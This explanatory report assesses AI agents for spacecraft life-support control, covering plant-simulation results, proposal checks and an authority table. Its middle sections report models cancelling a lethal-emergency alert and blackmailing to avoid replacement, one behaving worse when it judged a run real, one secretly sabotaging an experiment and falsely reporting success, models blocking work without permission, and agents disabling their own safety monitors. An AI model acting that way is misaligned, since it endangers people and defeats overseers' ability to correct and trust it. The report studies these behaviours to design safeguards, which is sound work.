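| Close off the leak | 29 surprise drills, some at night | The crew accounts for everyone and closes the hatch within ten minutes every time |
| Run the scrubber by hand | Each crew member takes over soon after waking, with another task to do | Carbon dioxide stays below 3 mmHg for an hour |
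| Catch a wrong diagnosis | The software names the wrong part during drills | No harmful repair goes ahead |
| Survive a shared failure | Cut each power supply, network and sensor in turn | Carbon dioxide removal resumes within an hour; alarms and manual controls keep working |
| Return to automatic | Leave a valve in the wrong position after a repair | The software or the crew finds it before the scrubber restarts |

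The 3,000 simulated faults would support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, but only for faults like the simulated ones. The 300 real starts would support only a rate below 1 in 100, but they include wear, sticking valves and other problems that a simulation may leave out. The 90-day run is meant to expose problems that nobody predicted, like the microbes and the network faults at Johnson, but it could not show that failures are rare.

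Some findings should stop approval even if the arrangement passes everything else:

- One event disables both the automatic scrubber controls and the manual ones, or causes a failure and silences its alarm.
- Someone in a drill cannot take control, or two people each believe that the other has it.
- The software could vent or flood a compartment while someone is inside.
- A serious failure occurs and nobody can explain it. Engineers on the water project needed about six months of experience before they could readily tell software problems from worn sensors and pumps.
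- The arrangement passes only with help that the mission will not have, such as an engineer on call or a quick answer from Earth.

After fixing any of these problems, engineers should repeat every test the change could affect and restart each test's count of clean trials from zero. Someone outside the design team should choose those tests, because the designers will be under pressure to keep the list short.

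## How AI agents have performed at running simulated plants

An AI agent is a system that uses a large AI model to choose actions toward a goal and carry them out through software tools. Agents can respond to faults that have no written procedure, which makes them attractive for life support far from Earth. Since 2025, researchers have tested agents on simulated chemical plants and a few small physical systems.

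### The usual design

In most of these experiments, the agent works in the supervisory layer. It reads sensor data and alarms, then proposes a change such as a new target temperature. If other software approves the proposal, ordinary controllers adjust the valves and heaters to reach the new target. Interlocks stay active, and the agent cannot switch them off.

Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, described an early version of this design as a loop:

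1. Monitoring software detects that a reading has left its normal range.
2. The agent proposes an action.
3. The software tries the action on a digital twin, which is a simulated copy of the plant.
4. A validator compares the result with the plant's limits.
5. If the action fails, the agent receives the reasons and tries again.
6. If the agent runs out of attempts, control passes to a cautious fixed policy or a human operator.

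Two experiments tested parts of this loop. In one, the agent had to find a route from a fault to normal operation on a map of permitted steps. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini always found a valid route within five retries. Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, succeeded on only 30 percent of the largest maps.

In the other experiment, the agent directly set the power of two small electric heaters while a fan constantly cooled one of them. On the real heaters, its average temperature error was about a third larger than a PID controller's, the standard type in industry. In a simulated version, its error was about three times the PID controller's. When the agent ran out of attempts, the software applied the best proposal so far, so the experiment did not test a handover to a person.

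Each decision took 34 seconds on average with the real heaters and 12 seconds in the simulation. The real heaters kept changing temperature while the model worked, so its information went out of date and it needed more attempts. The model also predicted temperatures poorly. One forecast was 3.3 degrees too high after only 30 seconds, which is a good reason to check proposals on a proper simulation.

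### Agents against conventional control

In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) used a much harder test, the Tennessee Eastman process. Engineers have compared control methods on this simulated chemical plant since the 1990s. Its reactor is unstable, and recycled material spreads disturbances through the plant.

The agent could change nine targets, switch on ready-made control features, start one of four prepared procedures, order a shutdown or do nothing. It made a decision when an alarm sounded and at least every two hours, up to 12 times in a 48-hour run. Alhazmi ran each of 13 scenarios three times, with different sensor noise each time. In the table, a trip is an automatic emergency shutdown.

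| What supervised the plant | Trips in 39 runs | Runs with needless changes, out of 15 that needed none | Average output (cubic meters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic controllers only | 15 | 0 | 754 |
| Full conventional control | 0 | 0 | 1,123 |
| Fixed rules for responding to alarms | 0 | 4 | 961 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high reasoning effort | 0 | 9 | 999 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low reasoning effort | 1 | 7 | 987 |
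| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 12 | 1,001 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 12 | 1,058 |

The agents did far better than the basic controllers, but full conventional control also avoided every trip and produced more. The agents made changes in 40 of the 60 runs where the right response was to wait, even though they had been told to show restraint and had an accurate forecast of what would happen if they did nothing.

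The agents' final diagnosis was correct in 60 percent of runs, compared with 8 percent for the fixed rules. However, avoiding a trip did not depend on a correct diagnosis. In a separate test, Alhazmi switched on the conventional override loops at the first opportunity. These loops cut production as pressure nears its limit, and they kept the plant running in every case across five types of disturbance. The agents could switch on the same loops, so the engineers who designed them deserve some of the credit for the agents' results.

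The agents' performance also depended on how the software presented the data. At first, its summary listed the target and measured values for product composition but not the difference between them. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 5 left the product nearly 14 percentage points off target in all three runs. After Alhazmi added the difference to the summary, the agent corrected the product every time.

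Even 39 independent runs without a trip would be consistent with a failure rate of about one in 13.

In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) found that an agent's value depended on the task. The plant was a simulated distillation column, which separates two liquids by boiling. Every five minutes, an agent using DeepSeek-V4-Flash set purity targets for a model predictive controller, which plans its moves using a mathematical model of the column. Rosenthal compared this setup with the same kind of controller working alone, over a planned 1,600 agent runs.

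When the column started far from its targets, the agent's error was about a third of the controller's at the 95th percentile of runs. When the column was already on target and the incoming mixture changed, the agent's error was ten times the controller's. About half of the agent's runs on the first task failed to finish, and Rosenthal did not test a self-adjusting conventional controller, which might have reduced the agent's advantage. The agent was worst at holding a quantity steady through disturbances, which is most of what a habitat's air system does.

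### Checking proposals on a simulated copy

Rosenthal then added a check. Before each change, the software copied the simulated column, ran the copy 30 minutes ahead with the proposed targets, and compared the result with nine safety limits. If the copy broke a limit, the software used the last target it had accepted.

The check missed the start of the agent's worst failure. In six of ten runs of one scenario without the check, the agent treated the column's drifting purity as its new target and followed it away from the correct value. With the check in place, the early steps of this drift still passed, because each step on its own kept the copy within all nine limits for 30 minutes. The check blocked later steps, which cut the error in near-worst cases from 11.5 to 0.77, but it then held the column at the last accepted target, which was already wrong. Adding one clarifying instruction to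 the agent's prompt prevented the drift in all ten runs.

The check also caused trouble of its own. It blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals:

- In 318 cases, it replaced a proposal that would have made control worse.
- In 221 cases, it rejected the correct target and then substituted the same target, which changed nothing.
- In 51 cases, it blocked the first proposal of a run. There was no earlier target to use, so the run ended.

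Most of the blocks occurred because the normal purity target was exactly at a safety limit, so a tiny overshoot counted as a violation. A habitat designer would make the same mistake by setting the carbon dioxide target at 3 mmHg, the normal limit, instead of 2.

Checking each change against a longer forecast does not necessarily prevent a series of changes from causing a trip. Alhazmi's check covered the next six hours, but all three trips followed a series of changes that had each passed it. The trips came 11 to 22 hours into the runs, as liquid slowly built up in one vessel or drained from it. In one case, GLM-5.2 made five changes to a plant that would have recovered without help.

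Claude Sonnet 5 at high reasoning effort still had no trips in 39 runs without the check. The short list of permitted actions may have done more than the check to keep it safe.

Alhazmi recommends a fixed rule that blocks changes when the plant is on course to stay within its limits and targets. Such a rule would reduce needless changes but might also leave people with more work. In a small pilot with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cautious version reduced the share of time the agent ran the plant without an operator from 100 to 41 percent.

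### Judging whether an action is fit to execute

A command can be within every permitted range and still be the wrong response to a fault. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compared five ways to judge an agent's proposals on a simulated acetone plant. The plant has eight ordinary controllers, 22 alarms and 11 interlocks that the agent cannot bypass. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of 20 fault scenarios.

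The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a stop with each model as the agent. Every proposal first had to pass a basic check that the command existed and was within range.

| Further check | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Review by the same model in a second call | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| 30-minute run on a simulated copy | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
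| Fixed rules | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Fixed rules plus a 30-minute simulation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

The fixed rules require the agent to cite readings from a trusted record, name the hazard, have authority for the action and follow the written procedure. They do not predict what the action will do.

Having an agent made a large difference for three of the four models, almost regardless of which check was used. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so differences of one or two stops could be chance. The rules seemed to help Llama much more than the other models, though perhaps not by blocking bad actions. Without a check, Llama did nothing in four scenarios where a pump failed. Under the rules, it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes, possibly because the form it had to complete guided it toward an action.

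Checks mattered more in another 100 runs, in which GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes while a fault lasted. The plant stopped in nine scenarios with no check, five with the simulated copy, five with the fixed rules, and 11 with a second call to the same model as reviewer.

In one unchecked run, a drum was leaking and the agent lowered its target level, which drained it faster. The plant stopped at about 23 minutes, compared with 46 minutes when no agent intervened. When the simulated copy was used as a check, the agent slowed production instead and kept the plant running until the leak ended.

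Vyas and Mercangöz compared the agents' results only with what happened when nothing intervened. A stronger comparison might have made the agents look less effective. Several of the rescued scenarios involved a failed pump with a working spare, which a simple automatic rule could probably have started, just as a habitat's software can start a standby scrubber.

In four scenarios involving a loss of cooling, no single action evaluated could keep the plant within its limits. The best response was to escalate the problem, and it would have been the best response even with a better check.

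### Fixed priority rules

A fixed rule can also settle conflicts between agents. In *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, Nogueira and Skogestad (2026) gave each control loop in a simulated dairy barn its own agent. The agents can conflict because fresh air removes carbon dioxide but can also make the barn too cold. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (Skogestad, 2026) handles the same conflict with ordinary controllers and switching rules.

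In one study, AI agents using a small model on one consumer graphics card made decisions every five minutes over four simulated days and recorded their reasons. The study's abstract reports no improvement over ordinary controllers. If the temperature agent asks for the fan to run at 20 percent on a cold night and the carbon dioxide agent asks for 50 percent, a rule that always takes the higher request gives 50 percent, however persuasive the temperature agent's explanation is.

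The rule settles disagreements without any check on whether either request is right. If the carbon dioxide agent wrongly requested 10 percent, the fan would run at 20 percent and carbon dioxide would build up. Replacing that agent with an ordinary controller would remove this particular risk, and the same rule could still give the controller's request priority.

### Tests on real equipment and in simulated habitats

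Physical tests are rare. *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) compares several ways for a language model to control equipment directly. Written instructions alone were enough for workable control. Access to past data helped the model adapt to new goals but could make it more sensitive to constraints. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, lists a greenhouse experiment of this kind and calls the models' ability real but uneven. The survey considers direct control suitable only in rare cases, for slow processes that can tolerate delays.

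One agent has run aboard the International Space Station. In *ASTREA*, Mousist (2025) used a language model to supervise a learned controller that managed equipment temperature, not the crew's air. At first, the model's decisions were too slow for the rapid heating and cooling in orbit. After Mousist matched the timing of the decisions to the length of an orbit, the system broke its temperature limits less often than the baseline.

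*Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) had agents run a simulated four-person habitat, mainly to test security. Another simulator, *HabSim* (2025), models how fires, meteorite strikes and moonquakes damage a habitat's power, heating and pressure systems, so it could provide faults for future tests. None of these studies shows that an agent can keep a crew's air safer than conventional control does.

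### From a simulator to a habitat

Studies by Alhazmi, by Rosenthal, and by Vyas and Mercangöz all used an exact copy of the simulated plant to check proposals. Alhazmi's copy also included the disturbance under way. To model a real habitat, engineers would have to estimate its state from imperfect sensors and guess what the crew will do next.

Suppose an agent proposes stopping the scrubber for two hours to save power when carbon dioxide is at 1.5 mmHg. A simulated copy of the habitat that assumes average breathing predicts a rise to 2.9 mmHg, just under the normal limit. If one person exercises hard for half an hour, the real level will reach about 3.4 mmHg.

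A real plant keeps running while software works, but Vyas and Mercangöz paused their simulated acetone plant during each decision. With the simulated copy as a check, GPT-5 nano took 118 seconds per decision on average and Mistral 7B took 405. When one of its pumps failed, the plant stopped after about 415 seconds if nobody acted, so Mistral would have had almost no time left even if the fault had been detected immediately. In the four-person habitat, carbon dioxide would rise by less than 0.1 mmHg during a 405-second decision after a scrubber failure. With a 1-square-centimeter hole, pressure would fall by about 8 kPa in the same time.

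The simulations also left out some equipment problems. The Tennessee Eastman scenarios had no added sensor or valve faults. The acetone plant had a faulty pressure sensor, but its interlocks always used the simulator's true values, which no real interlock can do. *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (2026) calls for hardware tests with noisy sensors and imperfect actuators, and for measurements of both the longest and average delays.

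A habitat also has more connections between systems to model. *Space AI* (2025) notes that a disturbance can spread among the air, water, food and waste systems. A test of the scrubber alone could miss that a change protects the air by overloading the power or water supply.

Alhazmi counted an orderly shutdown as a safe outcome, although no run ended in one. An orderly shutdown of a habitat's air system would not be safe.

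None of the three plant studies compared the agent with a human operator or had a person supervise it. The acetone simulation included only a scripted operator who asked to reset interlocks after the faults ended. These experiments therefore provide no evidence on whether a crew would notice an agent's mistakes in time. A wrong diagnosis might be harder to notice when an agent explains it fluently than when it comes from the simple aid in AutoCAMS.

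## Setting the authority of an AI agent over life support

The usual argument for letting a crew override an AI agent starts from older automation:

1. Automation sometimes gives a wrong command, because of a fault, bad data or a situation its designers did not foresee.
2. A person can sometimes recognize the mistake and correct it before it does harm.
3. Crews therefore need a way to override automation, unless taking control would be more dangerous than leaving it alone.
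4. An AI agent that can command life-support equipment is a kind of automation.
5. Crews therefore need a way to override an AI agent.

Accidents provide plenty of evidence for the first step. The second holds only when people have enough time and information, so a sleeping crew needs an automatic valve for a large leak. The fourth is true for this purpose because a scrubber responds to a command the same way whether an agent or a simple program sends it.

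The conclusion follows, but it does not show that an override designed for a simple controller would be good enough for an agent. Whether it would be depends on four more assumptions: designers can list the ways the agent can fail, its behavior in tests predicts its behavior in use, it cannot alter its own limits, and its explanations do not mislead people.

### Listing the ways an agent can fail

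A conventional scrubber controller reads a few sensors and follows fixed rules. Engineers can ask what would happen if each part failed. They will miss some failures but find enough to plan alarms, backups and drills.

An agent is much harder to analyze this way. It might invent a reading, misunderstand an instruction or carry out a good plan for the wrong fault. Engineers usually build some randomness into large language models, so the same input can produce different responses, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners. A model can also become less accurate as conditions move away from its training data, which could happen in a habitat whose crew has replaced worn parts with improvised ones.

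Designers can still list the commands an agent can send. If it can only change the carbon dioxide target and switch the standby scrubber on or off, an invented reading or a misunderstood instruction can only lead it to set the wrong target or switch the scrubber when it shouldn't. But the number of possible command sequences grows quickly with their length. An agent that chooses among five commands 12 times can produce about 244 million sequences. In the plant experiments, some series of individually acceptable changes ended in a shutdown.

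Limits on the air itself apply no matter which sequence of actions by the agent makes it unsafe. For example, if a separate controller takes over whenever carbon dioxide reaches 3 mmHg, engineers do not need to predict how the agent might let it get that high.

### An emergency alert in a simulation

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic tested 16 models as agents at fictional companies. In the most extreme scenario, an emergency had trapped an executive in a room with lethal oxygen and temperature levels, and an automatic alert had gone to emergency services. The agent could cancel alerts, a power meant for drills and false alarms. It had also learned that the executive planned to replace it with a model that had different goals. Of the ten models in the published results, nine canceled the alert in at least some of their 100 runs, and seven did so in more than half.

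Anthropic called the scenario "extremely contrived." The researchers designed their scenarios so that the harmful action seemed the only way for the agent to achieve its goal. They left out models that often canceled the alert even without a conflict with the executive, since those models might have misunderstood the situation. Anthropic knew of no similar behavior in real use at the time. The results therefore do not indicate how often a habitat's agent would endanger someone, but they show that the models' safety training did not reliably prevent such an action.

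A related scenario, in which the agent could blackmail an executive to avoid replacement, gives more direct evidence on whether behavior in tests predicts behavior in use. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 6.5 percent of the runs it called a test and 55.1 percent of those it called real. If a habitat's agent behaved this way, engineers who saw only the runs it called a test would underestimate how often it misbehaves in real ones by a factor of more than eight. Anthropic cautioned that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what produced its behavior.

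Later scores are better but hard to interpret. heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on Anthropic's evaluation, meaning none resorted to blackmail. But Anthropic explains in its report on Haiku 4.5, in a passage Willison quotes, that the model often recognized these scenarios, including one about attempted murder, as tests. Anthropic therefore did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in a real emergency.

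Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, ran 12 newer models through different simulations. In one, an agent at an AI laboratory had objected to an experiment and lost the argument. Over 20 runs per model, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment 11 times and Kimi K2.6 did so once. The other ten models never did, but they openly blocked or changed the experiment without permission in roughly a third of their runs.

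Twenty runs without sabotage are weak evidence, since a model that sabotaged one experiment in seven would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing them all. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the model that most often remarked that it might be in a test. A model that suspects a test therefore does not always behave better, so engineers cannot correct for that suspicion by adjusting their results in one direction.

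In a habitat, open disobedience by an AI agent would be much less dangerous than secret sabotage. If the agent paused a scrubber repair and announced its reasons, the crew would have hours to overrule it.

### Keeping limits out of the agent's reach

An AI agent with general software tools might be able to edit the settings meant to limit it, such as a maximum heater temperature, which a conventional controller cannot raise for itself. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its agents had weakened safety monitoring during internal coding jobs, and the company had no satisfying explanation.

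A limit is safe from the agent only if the agent has no way to change it. A switch that cuts power when a heater gets too hot works regardless of what the software does. If a limit has to be in software, it should run on a separate computer that accepts only a short list of commands and gives the agent no access to its settings. Before the mission, engineers can test the limits by logging in with the agent's permissions and trying to change each one.

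The agent could also get around a limit by persuading a crew member to bypass an interlock. Whoever decides whether to allow the bypass should therefore read the instruments before hearing the agent's reasons.

Limiting what the agent can see also helps. In Anthropic's control runs, which included no threat of replacement and no conflict over goals, the models almost never misbehaved. An agent that manages the air does not need to read the crew's email or discussions about replacing it.

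### Explanations that mislead

An AI agent writes a new explanation each time, and a false one may be detailed and convincing. Older equipment can also mislead people, as the valve light at Three Mile Island did, but that light always meant the same thing, so operators could learn what it did not show.

In one of the runs that Lynch and colleagues examined closely, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly kept the experiment from taking effect, then reported that it had finished normally. It admitted this only when the project leader asked directly about the settings. Specific questions can therefore help, but a crew may not know what to ask.

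Researchers are developing ways to make AI decisions easier to understand, but CISA and its partners consider it an open question whether these methods are adequate for industrial equipment. The crew can treat an agent's explanation as a set of predictions to check. If the agent reports that a valve is stuck shut, for example, they can check for low airflow on a gauge that the agent cannot alter. This will not catch every error, since some people in the AutoCAMS experiments opened the right readings and still accepted a wrong diagnosis.

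### The case for giving the agent more authority

Requiring human approval can also kill people, because an agent that needs it would do nothing if carbon dioxide, smoke or an injury left all four crew members unable to respond. Near Mars, advice from Earth could take 45 minutes to arrive. The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* describes the same problem for military satellites, which may have only seconds to avoid a threat. It calls for agreement in advance on which decisions a spacecraft may make alone.

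A small crew also knows less than the large staff it leaves behind. An agent could consult every manual, compare a fault with thousands of earlier ones and work through the night. If models keep improving, an agent may eventually make fewer mistakes than the crew. It would then be right in most disagreements, and a crew that often overrode it would make things worse.

Suppose a 30-month mission has a 5 percent chance of an emergency that the crew cannot handle, and an agent with full authority would save them in 70 percent of those cases. Withholding that authority would add 3.5 percentage points to the crew's risk of dying. Giving the agent full authority all the time would be worthwhile if its chance of causing a fatal accident during the mission were below 3.5 percent.

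Demonstrating this through experience would take about 86 mission-length runs without a fatal error, or 214 years with one habitat. Simulations could provide the evidence much faster, but only if the agent behaves the same way in them as in a real habitat.

The agent does not need full authority all the time, though. If it gains extra powers only when nobody responds, it can still help in most of those emergencies, and any mistakes it made with those powers would matter only when the crew was already in serious danger. The case for more authority is therefore much stronger for emergencies like these than for everyday operation.

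Improving a model makes it harder to build up a test record, because each new version is different software and trials of the old version reveal less about the new one. A crew bound for Mars could keep the tested version in control and use a newer one only for advice.

### Claims that AI is or is not ready

Published opinions about AI in space conflict partly because they concern different missions. Tremper (2026), in *AI is not ready to fly solo in space*, concluded that AI is not yet intelligent enough to keep human travelers safe among the unknowns of space. Camp (2026), in *Space tech*, agreed that AI copes poorly with unprecedented events and recommended that experts on the ground make the final decisions.

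*AI is ready to run spacecraft* (Halliwell, 2026) is about large groups of satellites that are becoming difficult for people to manage. The article's summary makes a weaker claim than its headline, that AI "will soon be able to help." According to his Space.com author page, *Martin Halliwell*, he is a partner in a private equity firm that invests in space companies, so he may have a financial interest in this claim.

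Wall (2026) reports in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027* that AstroForge plans to complete a mission without any commands from the ground after its spacecraft separates from the rocket. Success would show that a spacecraft can operate without ground controllers, but it would not show that an AI agent can keep people alive.

AI could be ready to run satellites but not to control a crew's air, because an operator may accept losing one satellite out of hundreds, while a habitat's crew has only one air supply. Camp's recommendation is also limited, because experts on the ground cannot make urgent decisions for a crew near Mars.

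### Guidance on AI in operational technology

In December 2025, CISA and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published voluntary guidance that covers operational technology, meaning programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance is aimed at critical infrastructure such as power and water systems, but a habitat's air system is also operational technology by this definition.

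The agencies advise that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions," because AI may be unreliable and can invent information. They describe other kinds of AI that work closer to the equipment, such as those that predict when a machine will need maintenance. Language models typically run on business networks, sometimes with data copied from the plant. An agent that commands a scrubber would go well beyond that use.

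Several of their other recommendations apply directly to a habitat:

- Check whether an established tool would do the job before adding AI.
- Limit AI's active control when no person is involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.
- Set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation.
- Train staff to check the AI against other sensors, including their own senses, and to keep their manual skills.
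- Record the AI's actions under its own identity, so investigators can distinguish them from a person's.
- Compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults.

If an agent checks the air system every hour and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of checks, it will produce about seven false alarms a month. With two real faults a month, nearly four out of five alarms would be false.

The agencies do not explain what to do when nobody is available to make a decision. They are also not entirely clear about what counts as a safety decision, since almost any change to the air system could affect safety. One workable interpretation is that a choice is a safety decision if nothing else would prevent a wrong choice from causing serious harm. Under this interpretation, an agent could adjust a carbon dioxide target within a range that a separate controller enforces, but could not decide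 alone to vent a compartment.

### NASA's rule on hazardous software

NASA's human-rating standard requires crewed spacecraft to have a way to limit the harm when critical software behaves dangerously and could cause a catastrophic event. Engineers must also try to prevent such behavior, but NASA acknowledges that it is very difficult to prove that complex software will never be dangerous. The rule covers wrong outputs as well as poor performance, including in software on the ground. It would therefore apply to an AI agent without being reworded.

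The right protection depends on how soon the agent's mistake would cause harm. Suppose the agent fully opens the habitat's oxygen supply valve while the crew sleeps. If a narrow section of pipe limits the flow to five times what the crew uses, oxygen pressure would rise by about 3.2 mmHg an hour. A separate alarm set to sound after a 5 mmHg rise would wake the crew in about an hour and a half, and they could close the valve by hand.

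The emergency valve that feeds in gas during a leak needs automatic protection that works without the agent, because people would have less than two minutes to respond if the valve opened by mistake.

A second copy of the agent would be a poor backup. NASA warns that similar backups can all fail when they meet conditions nobody anticipated, and two copies of one model are likely to make many of the same mistakes. A simple controller that runs the scrubber on a fixed cycle would be a better backup. The crew's survival also cannot depend on an agent running in a data center on Earth, since the radio link may fail.

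### An authority table for the four-person habitat

The agent's authority over each action should depend on how long people have to notice a mistake, whether they can undo it, and what separate equipment would protect them. This table assumes that conventional controllers run the air system underneath the agent and that the crew has a manual override that works without the agent.

| Action | Agent's authority | Time to notice a mistake | Can people undo it? | Independent protection | Evidence that would change the authority |
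|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose faults and give advice | Alone | Hours for most scrubber faults | Yes, until someone acts on it | Separate alarms and gauges | Ground staff review advice first if crews accept harmful advice in drills |
| Set the carbon dioxide target between 1.5 and 2.5 mmHg | Alone | At least 40 minutes before the normal limit | Yes, within hours | A basic controller rejects other targets | Add a veto period if many changes are needless |
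| Switch to the standby scrubber before the main one fails | Ten-minute veto period | More than an hour | Yes, with a switch | Simple software starts either scrubber if carbon dioxide rises | Allow alone after 300 correct changeovers on real equipment |
| Turn off equipment not needed for survival, to save power | Ten-minute veto period | Usually hours | Yes | A separate power controller protects life support | Require approval if it ever turns off something the crew needs |
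| Restart a scrubber that has shut down | Approval | More than an hour | Not if it injures someone working on it | A cover switch and a temperature cutoff | Allow with a veto period after 300 successful tests of the cover switch |
| Shut off the oxygen supply to stop a leak | Approval, then a two-minute delay | About a day | Yes, by hand | A separate oxygen alarm | Allow with a veto period if two sensors confirm leaks reliably |
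| Carry out a repair that has no written procedure | Approval for each step | Usually hours | Not always | The standby scrubber, which the repair must not affect | Allow steps with a veto period after repeated success on a copy of the equipment |
| Control the emergency pressure valve | Never | Less than two minutes | Not in time | Two pressure sensors and a relief valve | None likely, since simple equipment responds faster |
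| Vent a compartment, release fire-suppressant gas or close a hatch | Never | Seconds to minutes | Not if someone dies | Sensors could miss a person inside | Better sensors might justify a separate automatic system, but not the agent |
| Change its own limits, silence alarms or disable manual controls | Never | Possibly none | Not if nobody notices | None, because this removes the protection | No record of good behavior is enough |
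| Order the crew to abandon the habitat | Never | Often hours | Often not | The crew controls the escape vehicle | Better predictions would justify relying more on its advice |

A new version of the agent would have to repeat its trials. Some trials should feed the agent recorded data from a real habitat through its normal connections, so that they resemble ordinary operation as closely as possible.

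After a dangerous error, the agent should lose some of its authority, as it would during testing. This usually has little downside, because ground staff or the crew can take over its decisions.

### When nobody responds

If the whole crew is unconscious, actions that normally need approval should go ahead unless someone vetoes them within a set period. A simple timer should trigger this change, because an agent that could declare the crew unable to respond would control its own authority. The timer might do so when two independent meters show carbon dioxide above 4.5 mmHg and nobody has pressed a response button for 30 minutes.

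Waiting that long would add about 0.35 mmHg of carbon dioxide. The level would then take more than 14 hours to reach 15 mmHg, so the agent would have time to restart the scrubber and try again if the first attempt failed. The cover switch would still prevent a restart while someone had the machine open.

In Earth orbit, ground controllers could press the response button remotely and take charge. Near Mars, the agent would have to start without them, although they could still correct a slow repair. Its permanent prohibitions would still apply, and anyone who woke up could press the button to end its extra authority.
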